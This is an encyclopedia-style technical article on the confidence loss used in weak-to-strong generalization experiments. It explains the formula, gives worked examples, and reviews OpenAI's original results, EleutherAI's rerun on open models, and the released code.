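# Replications and variants of the weak-to-strong confidence loss

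## How the confidence loss works

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large pretrained model trained on a smaller model's flawed answers becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They reported that ordinary training on such answers recovers only part of what the larger model could achieve, and they proposed adding an auxiliary confidence loss to recover more. This loss reinforces the larger model's own predictions, even where they contradict the answers in its training data. On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. Other groups have since studied how much of that gain carries over to other models, datasets and kinds of task.

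### Three models and one measure

The experiment simulates a problem people may face later, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model takes the place of the human, and a larger model takes the place of the AI.

Burns and colleagues first convert each language dataset into yes-or-no items. A multiple-choice question, for instance, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and labeled 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They keep the two classes about equal in number, so that guessing scores 50%, and split the data in half. They train a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on one half with the true labels. It then predicts labels for the other half, and a larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on those predictions, including the errors. They also train a copy of the larger model, the strong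 ceiling, on true labels as the reference for full performance.

The weak supervisor's predictions are soft labels, meaning probabilities. A soft label of 0.3 means a predicted 30% chance of "yes", so "no" is more likely but far from certain. Naive finetuning trains the student on these labels with the standard objective alone, and is the baseline that the confidence loss is compared against.

To score a student, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

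$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In their small side experiment with photographs, for example, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student, a simple classifier on top of a much stronger image model, reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on true labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, which is a PGR of 0.415.

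Differences in PGR between papers can reflect the student's ceiling as well as its accuracy. When Burns and colleagues used a smaller image model as the student, accuracy fell to 60.7% but PGR rose to 0.578, because that model's ceiling was only 63.7%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was so narrow that one point of accuracy moved PGR by about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 or 6 for the larger student. PGR is meaningless when the ceiling is no higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

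EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of exactly 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't always mean that the student failed to learn. Naive finetuning rewards agreement with the weak labels, even though complete agreement would leave the student no better than its supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later used PGR to score every attempt by teams of AI agents to find better training methods in the same kind of setup.

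### The formula

For a single training example, the confidence loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability for "yes" and $f_w$ is the weak supervisor's soft label. The new term is $\hat f_t$, the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The mixing weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the hardened prediction counts. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to naive finetuning.

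CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability $f$ that departs from a target $y$. For two classes,

$$\text{CE}(f, y) = -\,y\log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

The target $y$ enters this expression only as a multiplier of the two logarithms. A weighted sum of two cross-entropies with the same $f$ is therefore a single cross-entropy against the weighted sum of their targets, and the loss has an equivalent second form:

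$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f,\ (1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f_t\big)$$

The second form is easier to reason with. In it, the student trains on a mix of the weak supervisor's label and its own rounded-off answer. This requires no extra model, since training already computes the student's output. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the loss with the same symbols.

Training a model partly on its own answers is a much older idea. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio penalized uncertain predictions on unlabeled data and showed that self-training, where a model learns from labels it assigned itself, is a special case. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) gave self-training a simple form for neural networks, using the model's top class as the label and recomputing it at every update. The most similar earlier method is bootstrapping for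 noisy labels. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) mixed each doubtful label with the model's current prediction. The "hard" version of their target differs from the one above mainly in the size of the weight and the choice of threshold.

### One example, three targets

Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's output is 0.8, so the two disagree. With $t = 0.5$, the student's hardened prediction is 1. Under naive finetuning, the target is 0.3. Under the confidence loss, the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$ at $\alpha = 0.75$.

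The student computes a raw score, the logit, and converts it into a probability. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logit is the student's probability minus the target. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the student towards "no" and a negative gradient pushes it towards "yes".

| Training | Target | Gradient on the logit | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
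|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning (α = 0) | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 | strong push down, ending at "no" |
| α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 − 0.65 = +0.15 | mild push down, ending at a less certain "yes" |
| α = 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.8 − 0.825 = −0.025 | slight push up |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the weak label still lowers the student's confidence, but less than a third as strongly. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the disagreement has almost no effect, and the student even becomes slightly more confident in an answer that its supervisor rejects. Burns and colleagues wanted this behavior for cases where the supervisor is wrong, but it also preserves the student's mistakes when the supervisor is right. The formula does not distinguish the two cases, so the method depends on the student being right more often than its supervisor when they disagree.

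The target also depends on which side of the threshold the student's output falls on. If the student had output 0.4 instead of 0.8 for the same weak label, its hardened prediction would have been 0, and the target at $\alpha = 0.5$ would have been 0.15 instead of 0.65. Naive finetuning would pull the student towards 0.3 in both cases.

Hardening also affects which examples the loss pushes on most. EleutherAI notes that if the student's raw probability replaces the hardened one, the extra term becomes a penalty on the entropy, or uncertainty, of the student's output. Both versions favor confident answers. At an output of 0.8, and before multiplying by $\alpha$, their gradients are nearly the same: −0.2 for the hardened term and about −0.22 for the entropy penalty. At 0.55, the hardened term contributes −0.45 and the entropy penalty only about −0.05. The confidence loss therefore pushes hardest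 on examples where the student is close to undecided, which are also where its own answer is least worth reinforcing.

### The mixing weight and its warm-up

When $t = 0.5$ and $\alpha > 0.5$, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's hardened prediction, however confident the weak label is. If the hardened prediction is 1, the target is $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha$, which is at least $\alpha$. If it is 0, the target is $(1-\alpha) f_w$, which is at most $1-\alpha$. When $\alpha < 0.5$, a confident enough weak label can move the target to the other side.

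Below 0.5 a sufficiently confident weak label can still reverse the student's answer. A "yes" from the student survives only if

$$f_w > \frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the weak label must exceed $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ for the target to favor "yes". The example's weak label of 0.3 gives a target of 0.44, so the student drifts to "no". According to Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, 0.2 is the weight that Reed and colleagues gave to the model's own prediction in hard bootstrapping. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues considered it too small to correct a wrong label properly. Reed and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, that a learner too skeptical of its labels could turn into a "delusional agent". Burns and colleagues set the maximum of $\alpha$ higher, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

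The student can learn from the weak labels even with a maximum $\alpha$ of 0.75, for two reasons. First, all examples share the same network weights, so the weak labels on thousands of other examples also affect the student's output on any given one. Second, Burns and colleagues use a warm-up that raises $\alpha$ linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. With a maximum of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and until then a confident weak label can still overturn the student's answer. Their language runs lasted two passes through the data, so the student has seen roughly a quarter of its training examples by that point. The student has to learn what the task is from the weak labels during this period, because its own predictions dominate the targets afterward.

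Without a warm-up, the student would reinforce noise. In OpenAI's published code for the paper, the student's final classification layer starts with all its weights at zero, so its first output is 0.5 on every example and the hardened predictions are meaningless. Lee had similarly argued for raising the weight on pseudo-labels slowly, because too high a weight disturbs training even on the properly labeled data and a gradual rise should help the model avoid poor solutions.

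The published code, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), does not follow the paper's schedule exactly, and its documentation includes a warning that settings differ. By default, $\alpha$ rises gradually from 0 to 0.05 over the first 10% of training, then jumps to its maximum of 0.5, rather than rising linearly to that maximum. Running the released code unchanged therefore tests a somewhat different method from the one in the paper.

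### The batch threshold

So far $t$ has been 0.5, the natural cut-off for a probability. Burns and colleagues instead recompute $t$ for every batch, the small group of examples that the student processes in one update, so that exactly half of the batch hardens to 1.

Suppose the student outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a batch of four examples. At $t = 0.5$, all four outputs harden to 1, and the confidence term pushes each one towards "yes". If $t$ is instead the batch median, 0.75, the outputs 0.9 and 0.8 harden to 1, while 0.7 and 0.6 harden to 0. For the last example, with a weak label of 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, this change lowers the target from 0.7 to 0.2, so the loss pushes the output of 0.6 strongly down instead of slightly up.

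This rule is needed because the confidence term has a degenerate solution. A student that answers "yes" to everything with full certainty agrees perfectly with its own hardened predictions, so its confidence term is zero. A small lean towards one class early in training can therefore reinforce itself. Arazo and colleagues found this problem in image classification. When most labels were wrong and the network relied heavily on its own predictions, the loss favoured predicting a single class for everything. They added a penalty that grows as the average prediction departs from the expected share of each class. The batch threshold addresses the same problem by ignoring the overall level of the student's outputs and using only their order.

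That protection also introduces errors, because batches are rarely exactly balanced. The language runs used batches of 32. Even with perfectly balanced data, a random batch will often contain 19 true "yes" items instead of 16. If a student ranked every item in that batch correctly, three of its correct answers would still be hardened to the wrong class. The published code reduces this problem a little by matching the share of hardened "yes" predictions to the average weak label in the batch. If the weak labels average 0.6, about 60% of the batch hardens to 1. The paper recommends this kind of adjustment for unbalanced data.

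Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had little or no effect for most model pairs and datasets, but significantly improved results in a few cases. It also adds outside information to training about how common each answer should be. This information is easy to supply for yes-or-no questions, but they consider the balancing practical only for classification with few classes.

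## The original experiments and their limits

The rise to nearly 80% is a median over 22 language datasets for a single pairing, the smallest supervisor with the largest student. Burns and colleagues also trained many other pairs, and the benefit of the confidence loss shrank as the two models got closer in size, eventually becoming a slight disadvantage.

### Models, datasets and tuning

All the language models belong to the GPT-4 family. They are base models, pretrained to predict text but not trained further to act as chat assistants. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and they span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 family, not GPT-2 itself.

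The 22 datasets include reading comprehension (BoolQ), school science questions (SciQ), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), tweet sentiment and four sets of ethical judgments. Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset until the two classes were equal in size. They also kept items that share a question or premise in the same half of the data, so a supervisor never labeled a question whose true answer it had been trained on.

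The original experiments turned a language model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next piece of text, with a two-output layer. This new layer started from the model's existing weights for the characters "0" and "1", so the student began with whatever leaning it already had between the two. In the released code, the student instead begins undecided on every example.

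Burns and colleagues used early stopping, ending training when accuracy against the weak labels stopped improving on a separate validation set. This needs no true labels, so it would also be possible in the situation the experiment imitates, but it favors the point in training when the student agrees most with its supervisor, including on the supervisor's errors.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tuned its methods on only 8 of the 22 datasets and only on smaller models. It did not tune them on GPT-4 or the other datasets, so its main result is less likely to come from fitting the method to the test. But it checked students against true labels many times while developing the methods, so the separation between tuning and testing was incomplete.

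The largest students were trained with a maximum mixing weight of 0.75, instead of the 0.5 used for the others. The paper does not compare the two values on the same student, so some of the extra benefit for large students could come from the higher weight rather than their size.

### Gains at large gaps, slight losses at small ones

With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. Their PGR on the language tasks rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. It stayed above 20% even for very weak supervisors and was often above 50% for the largest students.

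Burns and colleagues give two different accounts of how much the confidence loss helps. Their headline result is a gain of roughly 55 points from a baseline of about 25%. In their introduction, they report that when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, naive finetuning typically recovers about half of the performance gap and the confidence loss recovers nearly 80%, a gain of about 30 points. They do not reconcile the two baselines. In their announcement of the work, they place the resulting student between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

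Burns and colleagues also tested prompting as a baseline on seven of the tasks. They gave the student five examples with weak labels in its prompt and did no finetuning. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. A short calculation shows why a narrow gap is a problem. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If the student's accuracy is $s$, the supervisor's is $w$, and they disagree on a share $d$ of the items, then the student is right in this fraction of the disagreements:

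$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-w}{2d}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items. A student that is right on 90% and disagrees with the supervisor on 26% is right in about 88% of the disagreements, so reinforcing its answers mostly preserves correct ones. A student that is right on 72% and disagrees on 20% is right in only 55% of them. The confidence loss then reinforces almost as many mistakes as corrections, and it also reduces the influence of the supervisor's labels.

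Burns and colleagues suggest that their plan for aligning superhuman models might only need the method to bridge a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Their experiments include gaps of up to seven. The results most relevant to the plan would therefore come from the middle of the range, where the improvement is smaller than in the headline pairing.

Results also differ by dataset. On many, the confidence loss recovered nearly all of the strong ceiling's performance, even with the smallest supervisors, but on others it helped little or made the student worse. Burns and colleagues report that this typically happened when the gap between the models was small or when the dataset showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse even when they train on true labels. On inverse-scaling datasets, a bigger student is not a better judge of the task, so there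 is less reason to trust its answers over the supervisor's.

### Less copying of the supervisor's errors

The confidence loss is meant to stop the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. In one of two tests of this, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Under naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of its errors.

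The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly on items that the supervisor got wrong. A fall in overall agreement alone would be weaker evidence that the student copied fewer errors, because it could also come from rejecting correct labels. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels.

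Their second test tracked accuracy during training. When the gap between supervisor and student is large, the student often improves at first, then gets worse before finishing one pass through the data, as it starts to fit the supervisor's errors. To measure how much accuracy this loses, they stopped training when accuracy on the true labels was highest. This isn't a fair method, because it uses the true labels, but it shows how much a perfect stopping rule could gain. For large gaps, compared with stopping on weak labels, it added about 15 points of PGR to naive finetuning but only about 5 points to training with the confidence loss.

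The confidence loss removes much of this late decline, but it probably does more than that. If a perfect stopping rule added the same 15 points to the headline pairing, naive finetuning would rise from about 25% to about 40%, still only half of what the confidence loss reached.

The kind of error in the weak labels also matters. Burns and colleagues made artificial label sets that were as accurate as a real supervisor's labels but had errors in different places, such as on random items or the longest ones. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on the longest items especially fast, while random errors were hard to learn and did little harm.

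They then tried an extreme case, in which the supervisor's verdict was trivial to copy because every prompt included it, in text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The uncertainty on the 0.046 was ±0.108, so the average gain could well be zero, although the loss did help on several individual tasks.

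The most serious limit on the result within the paper itself is that its students may have been worse at imitating their supervisors' errors than future models will be. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, even under naive finetuning. The confidence loss therefore worked best on students that were already poor at imitating their supervisors. Future models that have learned from huge amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes very well, and Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make generalization look easier than it will be.

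The student may also have seen similar questions during pretraining, since simple science questions like those in SciQ are very likely in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. Reinforcing the student's own answers is useful when it has already learned the material, but the confidence loss could help less with knowledge that never appeared directly in that data.

### Other ways to reward confidence

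Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler penalties that move the student's probability $f$ away from 0.5 without first converting it to a definite answer. One adds $-(f-0.5)^2$ to the loss, and the other penalizes entropy. The paper gives the entropy term as $f\log f + (1-f)\log(1-f)$, which is lowest at $f = 0.5$ and would therefore push the student toward 0.5. The sign is presumably a misprint, and a reimplementation would need to reverse it.

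Both penalties helped in early experiments with linear probing, where the pretrained model stays frozen and only a new linear classifier on top of it is trained. Linear probing is much faster than finetuning, and the main confidence loss also first showed positive results there. When the whole model was trainable, the two penalties generally did worse than the main loss. This may be because their gradients are small. The squared term's gradient on the logit never exceeds about 0.1 before weighting, and both penalties' gradients almost vanish when the predicted probability is near 0.5. The paper doesn't test this explanation experimentally.

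These penalties also gave negative results when one class was much more common than the other, or without the rebalancing from the batch threshold. The main loss needed that rebalancing in only a few settings, so a rerun without it may work on most datasets but fail badly on some.

The product loss is a more distinct alternative. It multiplies the probabilities that the student and the supervisor give to each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

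$$\text{target} = \frac{f f_w}{f f_w + (1-f)(1-f_w)}$$

Training treats this target as a fixed number, so the student cannot lower its loss by changing the target directly. The table compares it with the other targets for a weak label of 0.3, with a threshold of 0.5 and a mixing weight of 0.5 for the confidence loss. A positive gradient pushes the student towards "no", the supervisor's answer.

| Student's output | Naive gradient | Confidence loss gradient | Product loss target | Product loss gradient |
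|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.25 | −0.10 | 0.34 | +0.21 |
| 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.15 | 0.63 | +0.17 |
| 0.99 | +0.69 | +0.34 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

With the product loss, an almost undecided student follows the supervisor nearly as strongly as under naive finetuning, while a very confident student hardly changes its prediction. This seems a more sensible way to divide trust between them than reinforcing a prediction the student holds with only 55% confidence. But the product loss never pushes a student away from the weak label's side, so a weak label below 0.5 always lowers the probability of "yes" at least slightly, however confident the student is.

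In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks, but it performed poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not help. Burns and colleagues still thought it could be useful because each target depends on only one example, not on a threshold computed across a batch, which might make the loss easier to adapt to text generation.

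General-purpose ways of restraining the student gave no clear improvement over naive finetuning in the original experiments, which tested stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank weight updates, weight averaging over training and a loss designed for noisy labels. These methods were not fully tuned, so the failures are weak evidence against any one of them. Together, the failures suggest that the confidence loss helped because it used the student's own answers, and that not just any regularization would have the same effect.

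### Chess, chat preferences and images

The positive results for the confidence loss are all on the yes-or-no language tasks. The paper has no results for the loss in the chess experiments, where the student had to write the best move in a given position. The batch threshold has no simple equivalent when an answer can be any legal move. The best method for chess was to train a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping, but it differs from the bootstrapping for noisy labels that their loss resembles.

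Their third setting was reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Companies use such models to train assistants, so this task is the closest to practical alignment work. Naive finetuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The confidence loss formula can be applied to this task because each comparison has two possible outcomes. However, Burns and colleagues say in their announcement that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", and they publish no figures for the loss on this task.

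First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring the human ratings, did raise PGR, by about 10 to 20 points. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent this kind of comparison. If so, the student's early preferences would be unreliable, and a loss that reinforces them would probably help little.

Preference data remained hard for hand-tuned methods on newer models. Wen and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on an open chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Their AI agents then reached 0.97. The four methods did not include the confidence loss, so the comparison does not show how well it would have done.

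The experiment with photographs gives no evidence about the confidence loss either, because Burns and colleagues trained the image students naively.

### What a replication can test

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original runs. The GPT-4 family models are closed, including the small ones, and the paper gives their sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's compute. The reward modeling data is proprietary. The 22 language datasets are public, but the plots label them only with numbers in a random order, "for confidentiality". Readers can see that some datasets gained a great deal and others lost, but can't tell which.

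Burns and colleagues released code for a related experiment. It supports GPT-2 and Alibaba's open Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Three of its five datasets, BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA, are among the original 22. It trains for a fixed number of steps with no early stopping. Burns and colleagues report qualitatively similar results when the gap in model size is large and the experiment is repeated with several random seeds. A single run on two models of similar size, which takes the least compute, is therefore a poor check of the original finding.

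The main claim to test is that the confidence loss beats naive finetuning by a wide margin when the student is far more capable than its supervisor. The original margin was tens of PGR points in the median over many datasets. A replication that failed to find this margin would count against the paper if the student and supervisor were several orders of magnitude apart, but not if they were similar.

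When the gap between supervisor and student is small, the confidence loss should either make no difference or hurt slightly. The clearest test would change only the student, keeping the supervisor and the maximum mixing weight fixed. This would separate the effect of the student's size from the effect of the higher weight OpenAI gave its largest models.

The effect should also vary between datasets, from almost full recovery to none. Two or three datasets could all fall at one end of that range by chance, so a fair test needs many datasets, with separate results for each.

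## A direct rerun on open language models

In 2024, EleutherAI carried out the closest public rerun of OpenAI's original language experiments, covering many datasets but using two models much closer in size than OpenAI's main pair. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Students trained with the confidence loss beat their supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to recover. They also beat students trained with plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the gains varied too much across datasets to establish an average benefit.

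### Setup and metric

EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets, made up of the 22 original ones, a second version of SciQ without its supporting passages, and two additions. The supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on three of the ethics datasets and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, so EleutherAI left these four out. Such a high score on science questions is surprising for a half-billion-parameter model, and may be due to clues to the answers in how the questions were written.

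Burns and colleagues calculated PGR from accuracy, while EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 and 0.8 for two true "yes" items, and 0.7 and 0.6 for two true "no" items. Its ROC AUC is 1, but its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 50%, because it answers "yes" every time. The batch threshold is meant to correct this kind of overall lean towards one answer, so ROC AUC misses any benefit from that correction. The difference in metrics also means that PGR figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

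EleutherAI finetuned both models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to selected weight matrices, as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, then at rank 8, the setting EleutherAI used, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in $W$. This saves a lot of memory, but it also limits how far the student can move from its pretrained state. It may also limit how closely the student can copy its supervisor's errors, which would leave fewer copied errors for the confidence loss to prevent. The evidence for this is thin, since Burns and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they tried low-rank updates on their own models.

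EleutherAI used a mixing weight of 0.5, as OpenAI did for all but its largest students. It changed the threshold slightly because its student processed one example at a time, updating its weights after every 32, and a single example has no useful median. EleutherAI instead used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions, which still hardens about half of them to each class. Training lasted up to three passes through the data, with early stopping based on weak labels.

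### Sixteen wins out of 21

EleutherAI ran two statistical tests on the differences between the confidence loss and cross-entropy. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to the confidence loss if the loss made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

A paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which grows with the variation between datasets. The test gave p = .135. With 21 datasets, this corresponds to a mean gain of about 1.1 standard errors, so the standard deviation of the differences was about four times the mean gain. The result is also weak evidence that the loss does nothing, since a 95% confidence interval would run from a slight harm to almost three times the observed gain.

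A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives less weight to extreme values, gave p = .079. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring direction, and compares the total rank of the wins with that of the losses, so the largest difference counts as rank 21 however large it is.

EleutherAI did not report a sign test, which ignores size completely and counts only wins, but the published count is enough to calculate one. If every dataset were a fair coin flip, the probability of 16 or more wins would be

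$$\frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=16}^{21}\binom{21}{k} = \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx .013$$

The evidence for the confidence loss is thus weaker in tests that give more weight to the size of each difference. This suggests that it usually helped a little, but that its losses tended to be larger than its wins. As a rough check, the ranks from 1 to 21 in the Wilcoxon test add up to 231, and a p-value of .079 means that the five losses had a total rank of about 75, assuming no ties. Their average rank was therefore about 15, compared with just under 10 for the wins.

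PGR could account for part of this imbalance. EleutherAI plots the comparison in PGR but does not specify whether the tests used PGR or raw ROC AUC. Because PGR magnifies small differences when the gap is narrow, one or two datasets could produce very large losses. The sign test avoids this problem because dividing by a positive gap never turns a win into a loss.

The p-value of .013 calls for some caution. The 21 datasets are not fully independent, since SciQ appears twice, and EleutherAI reports no repeat runs with different random seeds. The confidence loss was also one of about a dozen changes that EleutherAI tried, and if a dozen changes were all useless, the chance of at least one reaching .013 would be about 15%. But the confidence loss was the change with earlier published evidence behind it, so EleutherAI had a reason to expect it to help. The loss probably helps on most datasets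 of this kind, but this experiment doesn't show whether it helps on average.

### Two altered losses and other attempts

EleutherAI also tested the version of the loss that penalizes entropy instead of hardening the student's prediction:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,H(f)$$

Here $H(f)$ is the entropy of the student's output. When this loss is reimplemented, the gradient has to pass through the target as well as the prediction. With a fixed target, the entropy term would have a gradient of $f - f = 0$ and no effect on training. OpenAI's code for the confidence loss does treat the student's share of the target as fixed, but this makes no difference for a hardened prediction, because a tiny change in the student's output doesn't normally change its rounded-off answer.

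The confidence-window version keeps ordinary cross-entropy but trains only on examples where the student is unsure. It skips an example when

$$\left|f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| > t$$

In this formula, $t$ is the width of the window on each side of 0.5, not the hardening threshold. EleutherAI set it to the median confidence of the weak labels. If the median weak label is 0.3 away from 0.5, the student trains only on examples where its own output is between 0.2 and 0.8. An output of 0.85 gets no direct correction, even if the weak label is 0.1 and the supervisor is right.

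The window and the confidence loss both protect the student's confident answers, but they differ when the student is undecided. At an output of 0.55, the window relies entirely on the supervisor's label, while the confidence loss pushes the student towards its own answer.

EleutherAI judged that neither of these versions nor the confidence loss was "convincingly better than cross-entropy", though only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

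Several other methods that relied on the student's existing knowledge did no better. In one, the trained student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels, but two rounds brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the frozen student's internal activations, using the weak labels as targets. It tried using the probes' predictions directly, replacing the weak labels with them, and removing the 10% of examples where a probe disagreed most with the weak label. The probe methods occasionally beat ordinary weak-to-strong training but did poorly overall.

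EleutherAI suggests, based on these failures, that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, the confidence loss can recover little more, and the rest of the gap to the ceiling reflects knowledge that the model gains only from true labels. But the failures are indirect evidence, because a better method might recover more.

A later experiment on similar models found a sizeable gap between students and ceilings even with the confidence loss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, followed EleutherAI's setup with 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original tasks. Supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and students 7 to 9 billion. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%, and these averages give a PGR of about 0.46.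 On test items that the ceiling answered correctly and the supervisor did not, the students were right about 72% of the time. Some of the remaining 28% could be knowledge that a better method would bring out, and some could be things the ceiling learned from the true labels.

Goel and colleagues trained these students with the confidence loss, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the loss. Students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with their supervisor's, though this relationship was much weaker after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. OpenAI's models shared their architecture and pretraining data, while EleutherAI's supervisor and student came from two different companies. The two experiments may therefore differ in how similar the models' errors were, as well as in the size of the gap, which could be another reason their results differ.

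### Where the pair falls on OpenAI's scale

EleutherAI's main explanation for the weak effect is that the original experiments also showed little effect with models of this size. To place its own models on OpenAI's compute scale, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, that compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens (pieces of text), and that developers increase the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters. Compute then grows with the square of the parameter count $N$:

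$$\text{compute} \propto N \times N_{\text{tokens}} \propto N^2$$

Under these assumptions, the student, Llama 3 8B, used $(8/2000)^2$ of GPT-4's compute, or about one part in 60,000, and its supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, used about one part in 16 million. The student has 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor and therefore used 256 times the compute, a gap of about 2.4 orders of magnitude, while OpenAI's models spanned seven. EleutherAI circled the matching area on OpenAI's plot, where the results with and without the confidence loss were close together.

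The assumption about training tokens is the weakest part of this estimate. Developers often train small open models on far more text than a proportional rule would suggest, which would place Llama 3 8B higher on OpenAI's scale. The original benefit grew with the size of the student, so a small effect would then be somewhat more surprising. The rule also affects the estimated gap between the two models, which would be 16-fold instead of 256-fold if both had trained on the same amount of text. The guess about GPT-4's size affects where the pair falls on the plot but not the gap.

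Even with this uncertainty, the pair is far from OpenAI's headline comparison, so the rerun neither confirms nor contradicts the large gain reported there. EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models. The rerun does give a reason to expect little from the confidence loss at a scale that many researchers can afford. The loss also made results worse on some datasets, and a user without true labels could not tell which ones. EleutherAI argues that people supervising superhuman models would need a more reliable source of labels to check whether a method had worked.

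### OpenAI's code and the search for larger gaps

The code that Burns and colleagues released can be used to test much larger gaps, but its main script defaults to ordinary cross-entropy ("xent"), and users have to select the confidence loss ("logconf") themselves. Someone who copies the main example from the documentation therefore trains every student without the confidence loss.

A small hobby rerun followed that example, using GPT-2 to supervise GPT-2 medium. In a single run, the supervisor scored 65.0%, the student 65.5% and the ceiling 69.9%, for a PGR of about 0.1. The command used the default loss, so this result is evidence only about naive finetuning.

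An older script in the same release does compare the two losses, training one student with each by default. The example command in its documentation mistakenly uses "--loss" to select the loss, but the correct option is "--transfer_loss".

In the widest pairing the code supports, GPT-2, with about 0.12 billion parameters, supervises Qwen-72B. By EleutherAI's rule, the gap is about 5.5 orders of magnitude, much closer to OpenAI's seven. A comment in the code estimates that Qwen-72B needs about 60 gigabytes of memory on each of eight GPUs, even with a memory-saving optimizer.

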